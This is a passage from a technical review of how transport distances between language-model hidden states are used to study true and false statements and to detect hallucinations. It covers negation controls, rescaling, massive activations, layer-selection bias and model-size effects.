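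The "indeed" sentences are the control, since they also add one word in the same place but keep the original meaning. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (Wu and Khosla, 2026) likewise includes paraphrases that preserve meaning in its tests of how altering sentences affects the similarity between different models' hidden states. Of four controlled changes to meaning or structure, changing a sentence's logical scope reduced that similarity the most.

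We take the hidden state at the full stop, which all six sentences share. Suppose the plain true sentences (T) are at (0, 0) and the plain false ones (F) at (10, 0), and adding "not" moves everything up by 20. There are two simple possibilities:

- The hidden states might reflect only whether the city and country belong together. Right-country sentences then move to (0, 20) and wrong-country sentences to (10, 20).
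- They might reflect whether the whole sentence is true. "The city of Surat is not located in India" is false, so right-country sentences move to (10, 20) and wrong-country ones to (0, 20).

The distance between the negated classes is 10 in both cases, and a retrained probe would be perfect in both. The distance from the plain true sentences to the negated true ones (T′) is 22.4 in the first case and 20 in the second. These values are close because the common shift dominates them. To remove it, we subtract the average of all plain sentences from each plain sentence, and the average of all negated sentences from each negated one. This works because each version has equal numbers of true and false sentences. With F′ for the negated false sentences, the distances are then:

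| What the hidden states reflect after negation | W₁(T, T′) | W₁(T, F′) | W₁(T′, F′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the sentence is true | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Whether the city and country belong together | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Neither, because the classes have merged | 5 | 5 | 0 |

Poulis and colleagues found reversed rankings in early layers, which would fit hidden states that reflect only the pairing of city and country. For the "indeed" sentences, we would expect distances of 0, 10 and 10, because their truth values don't change. If these classes also merged, the extra word would be the cause rather than negation.

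With real hidden states, the zeros would rise to the sampling floor, because T and T′ contain different sentences. We could correct for this with Quemy's procedure, using 500 cities to choose a small set of directions and the other 500 to measure the distances. All six sentences about a city should stay in the same half. The directions should include the weights of probes trained on both plain and negated sentences, since the directions with the most variance may miss the difference between true and false.

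The matched pairs also allow a simpler check that needs no coupling. For each city, we take the shift in hidden state that "not" causes in the right-country sentence and subtract the shift it causes in the wrong-country sentence, which cancels any shift common to both. We then average these differences over all cities and take the component of the average in the direction from T to F. In the example, this component is 20 if the hidden states reflect truth, 0 if they reflect only the pairing, and 10 if the classes merge. To test whether it differs from 0, we can randomly reverse the signs of the cities' differences many times, recompute the component each time, and compare the real value with these values.

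This check can't replace the distances, because it gives 10 both when the classes merge and when the gap between them turns by 90 degrees. W₁(T′, F′) is 0 after a merger and 10 after a turn, so it distinguishes the two cases.

A paraphrase test can use statements about the same cities, reworded in several ways instead of negated with "not". Their truth values stay the same, so the simple check should give 0 unless the classes merge, turn or trade places. Unfamiliar wording could cause any of these changes, so we should record the perplexity of each version and include a control sentence that is equally hard to predict but closer to the original wording. If only the paraphrase reduces W₁(T′, F′), unfamiliarity alone is unlikely to be the cause.

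## Do transport distances between hidden states track wrong answers?

Several recent studies use transport distances to look for errors in text that a language model has written. In these studies, a cloud contains the hidden states of all the tokens in one answer, or in part of one, and the distance compares two pieces of text. In a cloud of statements, by contrast, each statement contributes one point, as the sentence about Surat does to its cloud of 1,392, and the distance compares two sets of statements. The spread within a cloud of tokens comes from the different words in the text, and its points depend on each other because each token builds on the ones before it.

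### Stretches of reasoning

*Hidden States Know Where Reasoning Diverges* introduces SHEAR, a training method that uses distances between correct and incorrect attempts at the same problem. To test the idea, the researchers had Qwen2.5-Math-7B make eight attempts at each of the 500 math problems in MATH500. They kept the 84% of problems that had both correct and incorrect attempts.

They cut each attempt into overlapping spans of 100 tokens, with a new span starting every 25 tokens. Each span's last-layer hidden states form a cloud of 100 points. For each span from an incorrect attempt, they used the Sinkhorn algorithm to approximate W₁ to every span from every correct attempt at that problem, and kept the smallest value. They treated spans from correct attempts the same way, comparing them with spans from incorrect attempts. Many problems have several valid solutions, so taking the minimum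 ensures that a span gets a large distance only if it is far from every span in the opposite group.

The researchers also measured how well the reasoning was going at each point by cutting the attempt off there, letting the model finish it 16 times, and recording the share of correct results. They left out spans that contained the final answer.

This success rate fell during the attempts, while the distance rose. Averaged over all problems at each position, the two had a rank correlation of −0.96. Most of this correlation probably reflects position in the text, because anything that rises steadily during an attempt, such as the token count, would correlate strongly with a falling success rate. Among spans at similar positions, the correlation was −0.055 near the start and strengthened to −0.225 later. At −0.225, the distance accounts for about 5% of the variation in the ranks of the success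 rates.

They also compared changes in success rate and distance from one position to the next within a single attempt. The correlation was −0.42 across steps where the success rate changed by at least one completion in 16. These changes are noisy, since at a true success rate of 50%, the difference between two estimates has a standard deviation of 18 percentage points, or nearly three completions. Noise usually weakens a correlation, so the real link could be stronger, but leaving out the steps with no change strengthens the measured correlation. Position might also explain some of the correlation, because the success rate and the distance both changed fastest in the same part of the text, and taking differences removes only a steady trend.

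### Hard problems and unusual reasoning

Problem difficulty could also produce part of the link. On a hard problem, seven of the eight attempts may be wrong, leaving only one correct attempt to compare them with. The smallest of a few distances is usually larger than the smallest of many. Hard problems would therefore have larger distances for their incorrect attempts as well as lower success rates, even if the hidden states carried no information about errors.

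This effect is reversed for correct attempts, because a hard problem provides many incorrect attempts to compare them with. Yet larger distances went with lower success rates in both groups, so the unequal numbers can't fully explain the pattern.

This result also makes it harder to interpret the distance as a measure of error. If the distance measured error, a correct attempt far from every incorrect one should be especially likely to succeed. Perhaps unusual reasoning is both far from everything else and hard to finish. Measuring each span's distance to other attempts with the same outcome could test this. If incorrect spans that are far from correct attempts are just as far from other incorrect ones, the distance mostly measures how unusual they are.

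The researchers also report an AUC that rises from about 0.65 for spans with small distances to above 0.97 for those with large ones. This AUC measures how well the success rate separates spans of correct attempts from spans of incorrect ones, among spans with similar distances. It does not measure how accurately the distance detects errors. Large distances tend to occur late in an attempt, when the outcome is mostly settled, so we would expect the success rate to separate them well there anyway.

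The distance between correct and incorrect attempts, divided by the average length of the hidden-state vectors, averaged about 0.67 in the first quarter of positions and 0.75 in the last. The attempts should differ least at the beginning, so nearly nine tenths of the later distance may come from sampling error and differences in wording. The researchers prove that distances should be larger after an incorrect attempt goes wrong than before, if the true difference is more than twice a bound on the sampling error. Their proof assumes that tokens are independent, which isn't true of real text.

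Oblovatny, Kuleshova and colleagues (2025) account for this dependence in *Probabilistic distances-based hallucination detection in LLMs with RAG*. They compare the prompt's tokens with the answer's, using maximum mean discrepancy instead of a transport distance. Shuffling would destroy the dependence between neighbouring tokens, so they estimate the null distribution by giving the tokens random weights that can vary smoothly along the text. They use the resulting p-value as their score, which makes short and long answers comparable. The same approach could provide a sampling floor for Wasserstein distances between spans.

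### Distances as training weights

SHEAR modifies a common form of reinforcement learning in which a model attempts a problem several times and a program checks the final answers. Standard training makes every token of a correct attempt more likely and every token of an incorrect one less likely, to the same degree, so it penalises the sound early steps of a failed attempt as much as the mistake. SHEAR multiplies each token's update by the largest distance among the spans that contain it, divided by the average length of the hidden states. The final answer still determines the direction of the update, and the distance affects only its size.

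SHEAR raised the average score on five mathematics benchmarks from 49.6 to 51.2 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, from 24.7 to 26.2 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 45.4 to 46.9 for Qwen2.5-14B. On five programming benchmarks, the gains were between 0.6 and 1.1 points. SHEAR also did better on mathematics than two methods that use a separate model to grade each step. The researchers chose each run's best checkpoint by its benchmark results, which inflates the scores, but they did this for all methods.

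Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Credit Assignment for RLVR on Fused Gromov-Wasserstein Geometry*, also use distances between token clouds as training weights. But they compare each attempt with an average of all attempts that had the same outcome and take a large distance from this average as a sign of novel reasoning, so a large distance need not indicate a mistake.

SHEAR's weights improve training, but the reason is unclear. Training still improved on the standard method when the researchers gave every attempt the same average weight, so it matters which tokens within an attempt get the larger weights. These tend to be later tokens, so position could account for some of the gain. Testing a version that weights tokens by position alone would show how much of the gain comes from the hidden states.

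### Does the shape of the cloud matter?

SHEAR did slightly worse than standard training when it used the cosine distance between the average hidden states of two spans. The researchers conclude that the full distribution carries information missing from its mean.

However, cosine distance also ignores the lengths of the means. If two spans have means at (3, 0) and (6, 0), their cosine distance is 0, but W₁ is at least 3, whatever the shapes of the clouds. The cosine version may have failed for this reason. To test whether shape matters, the researchers would need a version that uses the Euclidean distance between the means and changes nothing else.

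The Chamfer distance, one of the alternatives that did nearly as well as the Wasserstein distance, matches each point to its nearest neighbour in the other cloud, even if many points share one. Suppose one span has 99 points at 0 and one at 10, while the other has one at 0 and 99 at 10. The Chamfer distance between them is 0, but W₁ is 9.8. Since the Chamfer version still worked, the gains don't seem to depend on the exact matching of weights that defines a transport distance.

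### Disagreement between sampled answers

SHEAR needs to know which attempts were correct, but Ding and colleagues use distances without any such labels to detect hallucinations, which are fluent answers that are wrong or unsupported. They have a model answer the same question ten times with some randomness, calculate W₂ between the token clouds for all 45 pairs of answers, and average the results into a score called AvgWD. A high score means the answers differ a lot, which they treat as a warning sign of hallucination.

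A second score, EigenWD, measures how the answers are grouped. It converts each distance D into a similarity, exp(−D²/2b²), where b is the median distance, and then calculates how widely the eigenvalues of the similarity table are spread. The score is low if all the answers are alike and higher if they split into several groups. Because each distance is divided by the median, multiplying every distance by ten doesn't change EigenWD.

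Ding and colleagues tested both scores on two sets of questions about short passages (CoQA and SQuAD), on MATH500, and on summaries of news articles from CNN/DailyMail. The table gives each score's AUC for ranking hallucinated cases above correct ones, averaged over the four datasets. Of the five baselines, it includes lexical similarity, which compares the wording of the answers, and whichever had the best average for each model.

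| Model | AvgWD | EigenWD | Lexical similarity | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.732 | 0.743 | 0.715 | 0.715 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.743 | 0.744 | 0.723 | 0.723 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.732 | 0.735 | 0.705 | 0.718 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.701 | 0.690 | 0.680 | 0.691 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.722 | 0.710 | 0.689 | 0.700 |

AvgWD has a higher AUC than the best baseline for every model, but only by 0.01 to 0.02. If half the MATH500 answers were wrong, an AUC near 0.7 would have a standard error of about 0.02, although comparing methods on the same problems is more precise. Lexical similarity comes within 0.04 of AvgWD, so the text itself probably contains much of the information that AvgWD gets from the hidden states.

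The labels may favour measures of wording too. For CoQA and SQuAD, Ding and colleagues marked an answer correct if it shared enough words with a reference answer. A correct but wordy answer could fail this test, and answers of varying length would probably be further apart. For the other two datasets, they had GPT-4o judge the answers. AvgWD did worst on the summaries, with AUCs between 0.625 and 0.694, perhaps because an article has many good summaries.

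The randomness of the answers also matters. For Qwen3 8B, the average AUC of AvgWD was 0.637 at a temperature of 0.1, where the ten answers are often nearly the same, and 0.703 at 0.7. Using 20 answers instead of ten raised the average AUC only from 0.701 to 0.705.

Ding and colleagues also use the triangle inequality to limit how much AvgWD can change when the hidden states do. With K answers, and with εᵢ as the root-mean-square distance that the tokens of answer i move,

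|change in AvgWD| ≤ (2/K) · Σᵢ εᵢ

If the tokens of one answer out of ten move by 1 and the rest do not move, AvgWD changes by at most 0.2. The bound applies when each answer keeps the same number of tokens. It covers noise in the hidden states, such as rounding errors, but not a reworded question that leads the model to write different answers.

Ding and colleagues also used one model's hidden states to check another model's answers. They collected answers from DeepSeek-Chat and GPT-4o mini, treating both models' hidden states as inaccessible, and ran the answers through a smaller open model. With ten answers from DeepSeek-Chat and hidden states from Llama 2 7B, EigenWD reached an AUC of 0.889 on MATH500, higher than any score in the main experiments. Because Llama 2 didn't write these answers, the distances can't measure DeepSeek-Chat's confidence in them, only how much the answers differed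 once Llama 2 had encoded them.

### Detectors that compare other distributions

Some detectors apply transport distances to attention weights, which determine how much a model draws on each earlier or source token. Onyshchuk, Tarnavskyi and Sumyk (2026) found in *Layer-Resolved Optimal Transport for Hallucination Detection in NMT and Abstractive Summarization* that such a distance detects translations unrelated to the source text very well (an AUC of 0.937). On unfaithful summaries, it reaches only about 57% balanced accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

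*HalluShift* (Dasgupta, Nath and colleagues, 2025) turns the coordinates of a single hidden state into a probability distribution and measures the Wasserstein distance to the same token's distribution at another layer. It feeds these distances into a trained classifier, together with cosine similarities, attention features and token probabilities, so the classifier's accuracy can't be credited to the Wasserstein distance alone. *CrossHallu* (Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman, 2026) applies the method to six models in English and Arabic. For most models, a classifier trained in one language still detected hallucinations in the other, but generally less well than one trained and tested in the same language. Hidden-state features were the most informative group, but they include cosine similarities as well as Wasserstein distances.

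### From answers to classes of statements

SHEAR and AvgWD show that distances between hidden states can carry information about errors. This makes it more plausible that distances between true and false statements reflect something relevant to truth, but the support is indirect. Both methods compare answers to the same question, which keeps the topic fixed, whereas sets of true and false statements can differ in topic and wording as well as truth. These statements also come from researchers, so the false ones may not resemble the mistakes a model makes in its own reasoning.

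These results don't justify treating the distance between two classes as a degree of belief. Even for a single question, AvgWD measures how much a model's answers vary, not confidence that they are true. A model that gives the same wrong answer ten times has an AvgWD of 0, while one that gives the right answer in different words each time has a positive AvgWD.

A distance between classes tells us even less about a particular belief, because it is a single number for thousands of statements. Suppose the hidden states for true and false statements form two groups of 1,400 points each, 4 apart, and the model represents one true statement as if it were false. Moving that point by 4 changes W₁ by at most 4/1,400, or about 0.003, even though the model's belief about that statement might have reversed completely.

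## How do layer choice and model size affect the distance?

The Wasserstein distance depends on the scale of the hidden states, and the typical length of these vectors differs between layers and models. The same true and false statements can therefore be twice as far apart at one layer as at another without being any easier to distinguish. In some vectors, a few coordinates are also hundreds of times larger than the rest.

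### Vector length and normalisation

A transformer layer adds its output to the vector it receives. If every layer added a vector of length 1 at right angles to the sum so far, a hidden state would have a length of 4 after 16 layers and 5.7 after 32. If the vectors added for different statements were also unrelated, the distances between statements would grow at the same rate. Real layers don't add vectors this regularly, so researchers have to measure the growth in each model.

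Most current models normalise the vector before each layer's calculations, and once more before the output. A common method divides it by the root mean square of its coordinates and multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight gⱼ:

normalised hⱼ = gⱼ · hⱼ / √((h₁² + … + h_d²) / d)

The vectors (3, 4) and (30, 40) are 45 apart, but if all the weights are 1, this step turns both into (0.85, 1.13). A distance between hidden states can therefore include differences in length that this step then removes.

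Software often applies the final normalisation to the last layer's hidden states but not to the others, so the last point in a layer-by-layer plot is on a different scale from the rest. Wu and Khosla note a similar mismatch between the last layer in their plots and the hidden states in their main analysis, which differ by a normalisation step.

### A few very large coordinates

Researchers call the extreme values massive activations. Earlier work, summarised by Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, found that there are typically fewer than ten of them and that they are orders of magnitude larger than the values in other coordinates. They emerge in early layers, stay roughly constant through the middle layers and shrink in the last few. They stay in the same coordinates across texts, and often occur at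 the first token, a line break or a full stop. Many studies of true and false statements take their hidden states at the full stop.

A massive activation that is the same in every statement adds nothing to the distance between two classes. According to *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026), the hidden state of a token with a massive activation stays very similar across inputs, in both length and direction.

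A very large coordinate value can distort the distance if only some statements have it. Suppose a coordinate is 1,000 in 50% of true statements and 51% of false ones, and 0 in the rest. W₁ between the classes is then at least 10. With 1,400 statements per class, chance alone would produce an average difference of about 1.5 percentage points in how often the value occurs, so this coordinate could create a large distance even between two samples of the same class. The per-coordinate distance is less sensitive because dividing by the 4,096 coordinates reduces 10 to about 0.002.

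In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined six models from four families and found that a single coordinate in the input to one feed-forward block controls whether a token develops massive activations. They appear when this coordinate is large enough or, in some models, small enough. If even a small difference in this coordinate put true and false statements on different sides of the threshold, the distance between them could jump from one layer to the next.

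Whether this affects the final token probably depends on the model. In models adapted to speech, *Mitigating Attention Sinks and Massive Activations in Audio-Visual Speech Recognition with LLMs* (2025) found coordinates more than 1,000 times the median only at attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a large share of the model's attention regardless of their meaning. None occurred in the first or last layer. But Fahradyan and colleagues report that in Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3, massive activations occur in every token's vector and grow with model size.

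Outliers at other tokens could also affect Noise, the control made of random vectors. In the first version of their preprint, Dies and colleagues reported an average per-coordinate distance of 1.37 between Noise and true city statements. They drew each Noise coordinate from a Gaussian with the mean and standard deviation of the real hidden states. If they calculated the mean and standard deviation over all tokens, an outlier at the first token would widen the Noise distribution without affecting the real hidden states at the final token. For example, in a ten-token sentence, a coordinate of 5,000 at the first token and about 0 elsewhere has a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 1,500. That coordinate alone would add about 0.3 to the average over 4,096 coordinates.

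The model depends on such coordinates, so deleting them may not be the safest choice. When Fahradyan and colleagues set the six largest to zero in Pythia-160M, its accuracy fell from 41% to 21%, while zeroing six random coordinates had almost no effect. Earlier work had found that replacing massive activations with their average across texts hardly affects performance. The model therefore seems to depend more on their typical value than on their variation between texts, so replacing each one with its average before measuring the distance between classes probably loses little that the model uses.

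### Rescaling the distance

Suppose hidden states have four coordinates, which are independent within each class. In the first three, the true and false classes are Gaussian with means of −1 and +1 and a standard deviation of 1. The fourth has values around 1,000 with a standard deviation of 50, and its class means are 10 apart. A probe can reach 96% accuracy using the first three coordinates together, but only 54% using the fourth alone.

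The per-coordinate distances are 2, 2, 2 and 10, which average 4. The fourth coordinate contributes more than 60% of the total, although it hardly separates the classes. The table shows how three remedies change this average, with and without the fourth coordinate.

| Measure | All four coordinates | First three only |
|---|---|---|
| Average per-coordinate distance | 4.00 | 2.00 |
| Same, after dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation within a class | 1.55 | 2.00 |
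| Average divided by the typical difference within a class | 0.27 | 1.77 |
| Average divided by the mean vector length | 0.004 | 0.87 |

Standardising each coordinate works best here because it reduces the fourth distance from 10 to 0.2. The other two remedies divide the whole average by a single number, which the large coordinate inflates. The mean vector length is especially easy to inflate, because even a coordinate that equals 1,000 in every statement makes the vectors longer. Dividing by it then makes the two classes look close together, although the gap between them has not changed.

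However, standardising gives every coordinate equal weight, even those that hardly vary and may not affect the model's output, and the result still depends on the choice of axes. Dividing the full W₁ by the average distance between two statements of the same class removes that dependence, so it may be preferable when no coordinates are extreme.

The standard deviations used for rescaling should come from within each class, because standard deviations calculated from all statements together include the gap that we want to measure. With two equally large classes and a within-class standard deviation of 1, rescaling by the combined standard deviation turns a gap of 2 into 1.41 and a gap of 20 into 1.99, and the result can never exceed 2. A before-and-after comparison should use the same standard deviations for both conditions, because otherwise the rescaling could hide a real change in spread.

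Scale also matters when researchers average over models. In the first version of their paper, Dies and colleagues averaged distances over sixteen models and didn't mention rescaling them first. An average of 0.40 between true and false city statements could come from sixteen distances close to 0.40, or from fifteen of 0.1 and one of 4.9. Dividing each model's distances by its own True–False distance before averaging would give every model a similar weight, provided that distance is well above the sampling floor.

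### Which layers the main study used

For each model and topic, Dies and colleagues used the layer where true statements were easiest to separate from all other statements. The first version of the preprint lists 26 layers for Gemma 2 9B, which can't be right because it names layer 27 as the best for cities in the chat model. The current version corrects the count to 42, and the count for Qwen2.5 14B from 38 to 48. These corrections lower the relative depths of the layers in both models. For example, layer 30 of Qwen2.5 14B is 63% of the way through the model rather than 79%.

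The table combines the layers from the first version with the corrected counts. Each cell lists the layers for cities, medical indications and word definitions, in that order.

| Model | Layers in model | Base version | Chat version | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28 | 16, 17, 15 | 16, 19, 18 | 54–68% |
| Gemma 7B | 28 | 14, 19, 17 | 19, 19, 17 | 50–68% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 32 | 18, 17, 18 | 19, 21, 18 | 53–66% |
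| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | 18, 19, 17 | 19, 21, 18 | 61–75% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 18, 17, 17 | 18, 19, 18 | 53–59% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 42 | 24, 25, 23 | 27, 26, 25 | 55–64% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 48 | 30, 31, 30 | 31, 34, 30 | 63–71% |

The preprint lists the base version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama under both "Llama 3" and "Llama 3.1". The other two of the sixteen models are medical versions of Llama 3 8B, and their best layers are between 15 and 19 of 32.

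Most of these layers are a little past the middle, where massive activations are usually still present. The chat version's best layer was later than the base version's in 15 of the 21 comparisons and the same in the other six. So a difference in distance between a base model and its chat version may come partly from measuring the chat version at a later layer.

The same applies to comparisons between topics. In the base model of Gemma 7B, the city distances come from layer 14 and the medical ones from layer 19. The gap can be much wider in larger models. The current version includes Qwen2.5 72B, and the best layers for the three topics in its chat model are 79, 69 and 40 of 80. Raw distances from layers 40 and 79 could differ greatly for reasons unrelated to the topic.

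### The bias from choosing the best layer

Picking the layer with the highest probe accuracy makes the accuracy look better than it is. Suppose a probe's true accuracy is 90% at every layer and we measure it on 400 statements. Each result then has a standard error of 1.5 percentage points. The best of 32 independent results would average about 93.1%, and the best of 80 about 93.6%. Neighbouring layers give similar results, so the real bias is smaller, but it still tends to favour deeper models.

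*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) analyses this problem for measures of similarity between two models. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. With M pairs of layers, chance can raise the expected maximum by an amount proportional to √(log M), even if the models have nothing in common. Gröger and colleagues correct for this by shuffling the data, repeating the entire search after each shuffle, and comparing the original maximum with those from the shuffled data.

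For distances between classes, the equivalent would be to shuffle the labels, retrain a probe at every layer, and calculate the distance at the best one. Choosing the layer with one set of statements and measuring the distance with another takes less computation. Ding and colleagues avoided the search by always using the middle layer, which they chose to reduce sensitivity to layer choice. Fixing the layer removes the selection bias, but it doesn't show whether other layers would give the same result.

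Even when the layer is chosen using separate statements, the one with the best probe accuracy may not be the one where the classes are furthest apart. Choosing by probe accuracy also favours layers where true statements stand out from everything else, regardless of how well false statements separate from invented ones.

In the current version of the preprint, Dies and colleagues repeated their label perturbations at the two layers before the chosen one and the two after it, and the pattern of retractions stayed similar. This suggests that the probe's results don't depend much on the exact layer, but the check didn't cover Wasserstein or Euclidean distances. In the first version, they say they standardised the hidden states before training the probe. If they did the same in this check, vectors could double in length from one layer to the next, doubling the raw distance, without affecting the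 retractions.

The check also covers a smaller fraction of a deeper model. Two layers are 7% of the depth of a 28-layer model but 2.5% of an 80-layer one. Plotting the distance and its sampling floor at every layer would be more informative and would remove the need to choose a layer.

### From words to meaning

Different layers also represent different aspects of a sentence. Wu and Khosla measured this with representational similarity analysis in 16 models, from small BERT and GPT-2 models to Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. They calculated the distance between every pair of sentences within each model, then checked whether the pairs had the same order by distance in two models. In one experiment, one model received 750 sentences while the other received paraphrases of them or versions with the words shuffled.

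At the second-to-last layer, the rank correlation was 0.47 when both models read the originals, 0.44 when one model read paraphrases, and 0.22 when it read scrambled sentences. At the first layer, scrambled sentences matched the originals nearly as well as intact ones did, and better than paraphrases. Paraphrases became the better match within the early layers, and the gap widened through the middle of the network. Wu and Khosla conclude that early layers reflect which words are present more than their order.

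In early layers, the distance between true and false statements may mostly reflect differences in vocabulary. If the statements place cities in countries, and each name appears equally often in both classes, we would expect the distance to be small at first and larger once the model has combined the city with the country. A large distance in the first layer would suggest that the classes differ in wording.

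Negation also seems to have more effect in later layers. Wu and Khosla paired sentences such as "Nobody is riding the bicycle on one wheel" with versions that begin "A person is riding". This lowered the correlation from 0.43 to 0.18 at the second-to-last layer. The drop was smallest in the first layer, grew through the middle layers and shrank again towards the output. Testing negation at a single layer could therefore miss much of its effect.

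Wu and Khosla measured agreement between models, not the size of the gap between two classes, so we can't infer from their results how a Wasserstein distance would change with depth. They averaged the hidden states over all tokens, subtracted the mean across sentences, and used a measure that doesn't depend on the length of the resulting vectors. These steps make their method less sensitive to changes of scale, partly because subtracting the mean removes any massive activation that is the same in every sentence.

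### What "model size" includes

A larger model usually has longer vectors and more layers, and its developers may have trained it differently. Parameter count alone is a poor guide to any of these. Gemma 7B has 8.5 billion parameters and Llama 3.2 3B has 3.2 billion, yet both have 28 layers and hidden states with 3,072 coordinates.

A model's width affects the distance even if the way it represents the statements doesn't change. Suppose every coordinate has a variance of 1 and the two classes have the same distribution. Doubling the number of coordinates then raises the sampling floor of the full distance by a factor of about 1.4. If the classes are instead separated by a gap of fixed length, spread evenly over all coordinates, doubling their number lowers the per-coordinate distance by the same factor. One researcher could therefore find that distances grow with model size and another that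 they shrink, because they used different variants of the distance.

Many measures of similarity between models have a related problem. Gröger and colleagues show that they rise with width when the number of samples stays the same, even for unrelated representations. Earlier studies had found that larger models represent data more similarly. After correction for width and for the search over layers, this trend largely disappeared for measures based on overall geometry, though larger models still tended to agree more on which items are neighbours.

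Training affects the outliers. *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (2025) compares the largest activation in models of different sizes and suggests that massive activations emerge gradually with scale and level off beyond a certain size. However, *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) cites evidence that outlier coordinates depend on pre-training conditions and are not an inherent result of size. Two models of equal size could therefore have very different raw distances.

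### What the comparison of models shows about size

The sixteen models in the first version of the preprint have between 3.2 and 14.8 billion parameters. Dies and colleagues describe three patterns in how the five statement types are arranged, and these follow model family more closely than size. Llama 3.2 3B has the same pattern as the Llama models with 8 billion parameters, including the two with further medical training. The chat versions of Qwen2.5 7B and 14B also share a pattern, but their base versions differ from each other in where the Noise vectors lie. Gemma 7B and Gemma 2 9B are close in size but have different patterns. The base and chat versions have the same pattern in six of the seven pairs, all except Qwen2.5 7B.

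This suggests that neither size nor chat training changes the arrangement much within a family. But the comparison relies on the look of heatmaps, in which colours stand for numbers, and only Llama and Qwen2.5 have pairs of models that differ mainly in size. Even these pairs differ in both width and depth, and the Llama models come from different releases.

Dies and colleagues conclude that a model's familiarity with the content, rather than linguistic similarity or model scale, determines how stable its representations are. Here, stability refers to how little a probe changes when it is retrained with new labels, not to the size of the distances. There is also little evidence for the claim about scale, since the largest model has fewer than five times as many parameters as the smallest, and the main text reports no analysis of stability by size.

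The current version adds five larger models: two versions of Gemma 3 27B, two of Qwen2.5 72B and one of Llama 3.3 70B. It uses Euclidean distances, so the published Wasserstein distances between true and false statements still cover only models of up to about 15 billion parameters.

The larger models do allow a comparison of familiarity within one family, which the current version estimates from the average probability that a model assigns to the last part of a statement, such as the country's name. For true city statements, this was 0.217 in the base version of Qwen2.5 7B, 0.223 in the 14B model and 0.231 in the 72B model. For invented cities, it was about 0.02 in all three. If familiarity mainly determines how the classes are arranged, we would expect size to make little difference here. This isn't a direct test, because the numbers come from the models' predictions and not from distances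 between hidden states.

Evidence from hallucination detection is similarly limited. In Ding and colleagues' experiments, AvgWD worked slightly better for Qwen3 32B than for Qwen3 8B, but most of this gain came from SQuAD, where the AUC rose from 0.656 to 0.718. On the other three datasets, it rose by 0.015 or less.

None of these studies isolates the effect of model size on the distance between true and false statements. The Pythia models would suit such a test, because their developers trained models of many sizes on the same data in the same order. Researchers could give every model the same statements, standardise the coordinates within each class, and compare the distance with its sampling floor at each relative depth. They would also need to check which facts each model has learned, because a small model that hasn't learned where Surat is would show a small distance for statements about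 its location, whatever the width of the model's vectors.
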